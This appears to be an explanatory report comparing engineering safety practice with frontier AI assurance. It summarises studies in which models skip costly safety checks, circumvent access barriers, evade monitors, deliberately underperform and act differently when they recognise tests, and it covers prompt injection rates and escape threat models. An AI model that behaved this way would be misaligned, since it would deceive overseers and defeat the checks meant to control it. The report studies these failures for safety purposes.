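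Deducting points for inspections, by contrast, made models inspect less often. In a second experiment with 50 situations, all four models inspected every time when inspecting deducted no points and created no duties. When it deducted 60 points, the rate fell to 72 per cent for Opus 4.8, 33 per cent for GPT-5.5, 32 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 18 per cent for o3. Some of this drop is sensible under the scoring, since an inspection is worth less than 60 points when problems are unlikely. A developer would still not want an agent to skip a safety audit because the audit used up part of its budget.

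Tafveez also looked for wilful ignorance, in which people avoid learning something because they would then have to act on it. He found little sign of it, as a duty alone to fix any problems hardly deterred the models from inspecting. When inspection was free, o3's inspection rate fell to 40 per cent if a finding could also delay or cancel the project, and recovered to 86 per cent when Tafveez removed that threat but kept the duty. When inspection was expensive, mentioning a duty raised the rate for two models, from 33 to 55 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 72 to 96 per cent for Opus 4.8, perhaps because the duty made the check seem like part of the procedure.

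Models that inspected did not always act on what they found. When a finding called for a halt, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 always halted, GPT-5.5 halted 94 per cent of the time, and o3 88 per cent. A second AI classified the models' reasons for choosing partial fixes and judged most of the fixes by three of the four models to be for show. Those judgements are less reliable than the inspection counts.

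The experiment used invented points and written scenarios, and Tafveez chose the 50 situations partly because models had tended to skip inspection in them, so the percentages do not predict how often agents skip checks in real work. The direction of the effects is more useful. A company should expect fewer safety checks if it counts them against an agent's time or computing budget and rewards the agent for finishing. It can avoid this by running the checks automatically, outside the agent's control, as OpenAI now does with its monitor.

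## Whether engineering precedents apply to AI

AI developers have begun to borrow safety cases, outside assessors and staged approval from older industries. Researchers disagree about whether these practices can work for systems as general and poorly understood as frontier models.

### Achiam's case for a specification

Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI would become safe if developers adopted the best practices of other engineering professions. He worried that AI could cause human extinction, but he thought most people who shared that worry had made a very dumb mistake by rejecting those practices wholesale. In 2022 he complained that almost nobody in the field was saying "We just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification". He meant hundreds of pages setting out, for each area of use, how an AI should behave and how much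 error engineers would accept.

Developers have since described the behaviour they want more readily than they have set tolerances for it. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long description of this kind, and OpenAI trains its models on examples of how to apply it. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes a test in which the model met a barrier during office work, such as an access-denied error. OpenAI wanted the model to respect the barrier every time, but at the highest reasoning setting Astra looked for a way around it in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's account of the test does not give a maximum acceptable failure rate, whereas a bridge designer would have set a limit for sway before testing began.

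### How engineers approve flight-control software

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, compare AI with critical systems such as autopilots. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, break the traditional process into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the crew and how often each sensor fails.
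2. State what the system must do, such as hold the aircraft's altitude within a set range.
3. Look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. Set safety requirements, for example that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard, including new ones that the safety equipment creates.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the design and the finished system meet the requirements.
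8. Assemble an assurance case, the argument that all this is enough to justify putting the aircraft into service.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in step 7, even though engineers rely mostly on code reviews, automated code analysis and testing for that step. They trace the accidents to step 5 and the steps that feed into it. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

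A general-purpose AI model goes into many products, so its developer can't complete the first five steps on this list for all of them. Steps 6 and 7 are difficult because the model learned its behaviour and nobody knows in detail how it works. Testers can only observe it from outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby say gives very low confidence.

Aviation could not have relied on outside observation either. One target for critical systems is a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. They instead get most of their confidence from understanding the design. AI developers face the same sampling problem but lack a comparable understanding of their systems.

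### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worked for about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm that built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe. He did not build such systems himself and does not claim to be an expert. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), he answers Achiam both no and yes.

The practices he saw at the firm depended on knowing exactly what a device should do and where it would operate. Engineers used a model to predict the device's performance, then compared test measurements with those predictions. A mismatch showed that they had left something out, even if the device had passed the test. A developer who records only whether an AI model passed or failed learns much less from a test.

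Byrnes thinks this approach would not work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could found and run an innovative company by itself. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for Amazon's cloud-computing business in 1994, because no such business existed. An AGI would likewise be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought of.

Byrnes also believes the practices are the minimum needed to make something work the first time in a new situation. The solar probe's sensor had to work on its first trip into the sun's corona, and it did. The first AGIs able to seize power permanently would likewise have to behave well the first time. He suspects engineers would have to specify an AGI's motives or disposition instead of its actions, and he admits he does not know how.

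Achiam and Byrnes are partly discussing different systems. Achiam wants documents for particular areas of use, while Byrnes is concerned with an autonomous agent that he expects will not be a language model. A specification could be useful for a customer-service model without being useful for Byrnes's AGI.

One objection is that developers need to specify only what an AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a clever AI that follows the letter of such a list will find loopholes, while one that follows the spirit needs only the instruction "Don't do bad things". The second claim is too strong, because even a well-meaning agent may not know whether its owner would object to a particular action. OpenAI blamed part of the July 2026 trouble in AISI's tests on instructions that did not explain how agents could use the internet, and a longer specification could have covered that.

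### Narrower goals

One reader commented under the post that Byrnes was asking too much of engineering. Vehicle engineers make cars safer without solving every problem that cars cause for society. AI engineers could likewise aim for narrow targets, such as a model that resists certain kinds of attack 99.99 per cent of the time on a single response.

Byrnes compares this to making a car reliable on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour. The same car might fail every time at high speed in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability (consistent performance in known conditions) from robustness (good performance when conditions change). He thinks language models are more reliable than robust, and points out that nobody has yet made one that users cannot trick into breaking its rules.

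Results in the GPT-6 Astra system card partly support both of them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. On OpenAI's own automated attacks, the failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of 18. On a different set of attacks from Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts fell from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 per cent for Astra, a factor of about three. OpenAI had trained Astra against an automated attacker like the one in its own test, so the smaller gain on Gray Swan's attacks is probably the better guide to new ones. The two measures differ, but this narrow training seems to have helped outside its original conditions, though by much less than on OpenAI's own test.

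Even a target of 99.99 per cent reliability per decision would be too low for a long task. If an agent makes 10,000 separate decisions and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that all go right is only 37 per cent.

### What an AI should have to withstand

Building engineers share a definition of an earthquake record, even though they disagree about which records to use. AI testers have no standard equivalent of an earthquake record or a crash barrier. Nuclear engineers face a similar variety of dangers and handle them with design basis events, the worst cases they consider credible, such as the largest tsunami that might reach a plant. A plant that can survive those events should survive anything milder.

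Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can easily draw up an adequate list of AI's dangers. They find that the safety commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul concentrate on catastrophic misuse, with no explanation of why those dangers were chosen over others. They also want developers to study representative uses in detail, since a small harm may become intolerable when millions of people experience it.

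Earthquake engineering also began without measurements, so Danusso had to invent a ground motion. Later engineers replaced such assumptions with measurements. AI companies can collect measurements much faster because they have records of how people use their models. OpenAI already builds some tests from difficult conversations with real users. But those records belong to the companies, and the events that matter most are rare in ordinary use.

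Misuse also differs from an earthquake because an attacker looks for the weakest point and changes tactics after a failed attempt. Security engineers have long faced this problem, and they define design basis threats to describe the attackers a system must resist. These threats are a closer precedent for AI misuse than the ground motions used in earthquake engineering.

### When use differs from the test

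Older engineering fields often tested for the wrong conditions. The B-47 flew lower and heavier than its designers had planned, and the wave statistics in IMO's guidelines did not fit the Pacific swells that struck the Maersk Essen. Similarly, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The Air Force took a comparable step when it began recording the loads on aircraft in service.

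Learning from use works only if early failures are small enough to survive. Byrnes compares gradual testing of AI to checking whether a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere by first setting off a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful. Neither test would show that the full-sized bomb was safe. The comparison fits a danger that appears suddenly at some threshold, but it fits less well if weaker models show milder forms of the same fault, as OpenAI's did. Still, nobody can be sure that every fault will appear in a milder form first.

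Engineers can also restrict where a system operates. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model for only one use, such as writing code on an isolated network.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding guards, simple and well-understood devices that keep a complicated system within safe limits. Operators of a nuclear reactor can watch a few pressures, flows and temperatures without modelling everything inside the core. The chance that a harmful action gets through is

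P = p · q

where p is the chance that the model attempts the action and q is the chance that the guard misses such an attempt. If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, then P is 1 in 100,000. But q has to be measured on the model's own attempts. If the model can disguise half of them, P rises to 1 in 2,000.

This is a real concern for guards that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a switch that cuts power to a data centre. Engineers can understand such a switch far better than they can understand the model. The switch is useful only if someone notices the danger in time and the model has not already copied itself elsewhere.

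### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a concrete column, an AI model may behave differently because someone is testing it. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported how often a model remarked in its reasoning, during an experimental training run, that it might be in an alignment test. The rate rose from 2 per cent early in the run to 20.6 per cent late in it.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) explains that the run was part of o3's training, before any safety training. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests, so the model developed the habit without practising on them. On tests of ability, it never remarked that it might be in an alignment test.

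The model also behaved differently when it recognised a test. Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo, reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the model acted covertly more often when researchers removed remarks about testing from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. Apollo also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception came partly from recognising the tests, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic still judged the model safe but called for more realistic tests.

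Safety training did not reliably remove the habit. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean any reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, even when the model doesn't think it is being tested. The table compares o3 late in the experimental run with the version OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
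| Recording readings honestly | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Answering questions without deliberately underperforming | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the apparent success in the second row means the model became more honest or only stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Hobbhahn has the same worry about any attempt to train such thoughts away. The remarks were rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT responses.

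Researchers can also measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. One pitfall is that every judging model rated one Claude model's real conversations as the least test-like, which Li and colleagues adjusted for.

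*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that evaluation awareness in small models depends on a few words or phrases, while models approaching 12 billion parameters reason more about the situation. Testers can fix a telltale phrase much more easily than an implausible situation.

The damage to the evidence can be calculated. Suppose a safe model always passes a test. An unsafe one recognises the test and behaves well with probability r, and otherwise misbehaves with probability f. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by

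1 / [r + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

With r = 0 and f = 0.9, a pass multiplies the odds by 10, so a tester who starts at 50 per cent ends at 91 per cent. With r = 0.8, the factor is only 1.2 and the tester ends at 55 per cent. Repeating the test helps if recognition is random on each run. If the model recognises the same scenario every time, even ten passes multiply the odds by only 1.25.

Carmakers provide the best-known precedent. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and the European Union later added a road test to its approval procedure. AI companies can similarly compare a model's test results with its behaviour in monitored use. But nobody programmed the equivalent behaviour into o3, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their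 software on purpose, so investigators could find the code and courts could punish the company.

A closer parallel comes from simulated evolution. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop reproducing while it ran.

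### Harm before release

Korzekwa uses "product safety" to mean regulation in which a developer builds a product, tests it, and then either releases it or reworks it. This protects the public from a faulty brake line because the brake line is harmless until the car reaches the road. He argues that this approach fails for advanced AI because tests of a finished model do not reliably predict how it will behave, and because a capable model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Refusing to approve a model's release achieves little if the model has already escaped.

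Korzekwa published this in February 2023, and the break-ins of 2026 confirmed his second reason. His first reason is only partly right, since tests did lead OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. He accepts that rules modelled on product safety may be useful alongside others, but objects to relying on them alone.

The argument works better against crash tests than against engineering in general. Nuclear engineers have always had to consider harm from experiments, and in 1986 operators at Chernobyl destroyed a reactor during a safety test. Regulators license reactors before anyone starts them and supervise them throughout their operating lives. The equivalent for AI would be controls before training and before internal use. OpenAI has moved in this direction by requiring Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, limiting access at first and encrypting stored copies of the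 model. Unlike a reactor's operator, however, OpenAI judges its own compliance, as it does with its release rules.

### Models that change faster than codes

The dynamic standard for airliner seats took 21 years to reach all new aircraft, whereas an AI test can become obsolete in months. For the Astra system card, OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models scored too well for the results to be informative. OpenAI also updated some of the card's alignment tests within three weeks of publication.

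Older industries also improved their products faster than they rewrote their safety codes, but a car or aircraft usually stayed in production long enough for the codes to be updated. Two of their solutions suit AI better than a fixed code. One is to let a body outside the legislature set the tests, as the insurers' institute did when it added passenger-side crash ratings a year after finding the weakness. The other is to write the safety goal into law and require the developer to argue that it has met the goal, using whatever tests are necessary. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases on this basis in 1965.

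### What a safety case adds

A safety case links a claim to evidence through an explicit argument, so it can combine static checks with dynamic tests. Suppose a company claims that a coding agent is acceptably safe to use on an isolated network. For static evidence, engineers check the settings to confirm that the network has no internet connection and that the agent's account cannot switch off the monitor. For dynamic evidence, they have other agents try to escape for several days and measure how often the monitor catches planted misbehaviour. The company then argues that the agent can destroy at most some replaceable data, because it cannot leave the network and staff can stop it quickly.

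Correct settings would not be enough evidence here, because the software could still contain an unknown flaw. A failed escape attempt would also mean little if someone could later connect the network to the internet.

Bloomfield and Rushby's version, Assurance 2.0, requires each step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. Reviewers add "defeaters", which are specific reasons the argument might be wrong. In the example, one defeater is that the agents recognised the escape exercise and held back. The company must disprove each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Assurance 2.0 also requires a theory that connects what testers measured to what they want to know. For AI, that theory is mostly missing. A tester can measure that an agent did not escape in 100 attempts, but has no established way to infer from that how a newer agent will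 behave next month.

Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, helped bring safety cases to AI companies, arguing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, contend that AI researchers have since adopted the name without much of the method. They mainly object that most of these safety cases cover only the decision to deploy. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of choices its makers made throughout its development, with a bird-strike test as one step among many.

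Feakins and colleagues also find errors in how safety cases are constructed. In one published example, a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results are sufficient. Another proposal would turn successful arguments into fixed standards, which safety cases exist to avoid. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to justify a decision it has already made. Some AI researchers reject safety cases for a similar reason. They expect developers to argue for a conclusion instead of gathering evidence.

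OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 answer only part of the main complaint, because they cover training but not the rest of a model's life.

Feakins and colleagues' own example has weaknesses too. They sketch an argument that a frontier system will not lead to a catastrophe, based on controls for two dangers, weapons assistance and deceptive behaviour. By the standard of Assurance 2.0, the argument fails unless those are the only two ways a catastrophe could happen. They intend it only as an illustration, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider listing the dangers one of the hardest steps, even for aircraft.

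They also cite an example of reducing a risk, a training method from OpenAI and Apollo that cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Hobbhahn says some of the alignment training in the same project at least doubled the model's awareness of being tested. To make a sound safety case, developers would have to work out how much of the improvement came from that awareness, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do so.
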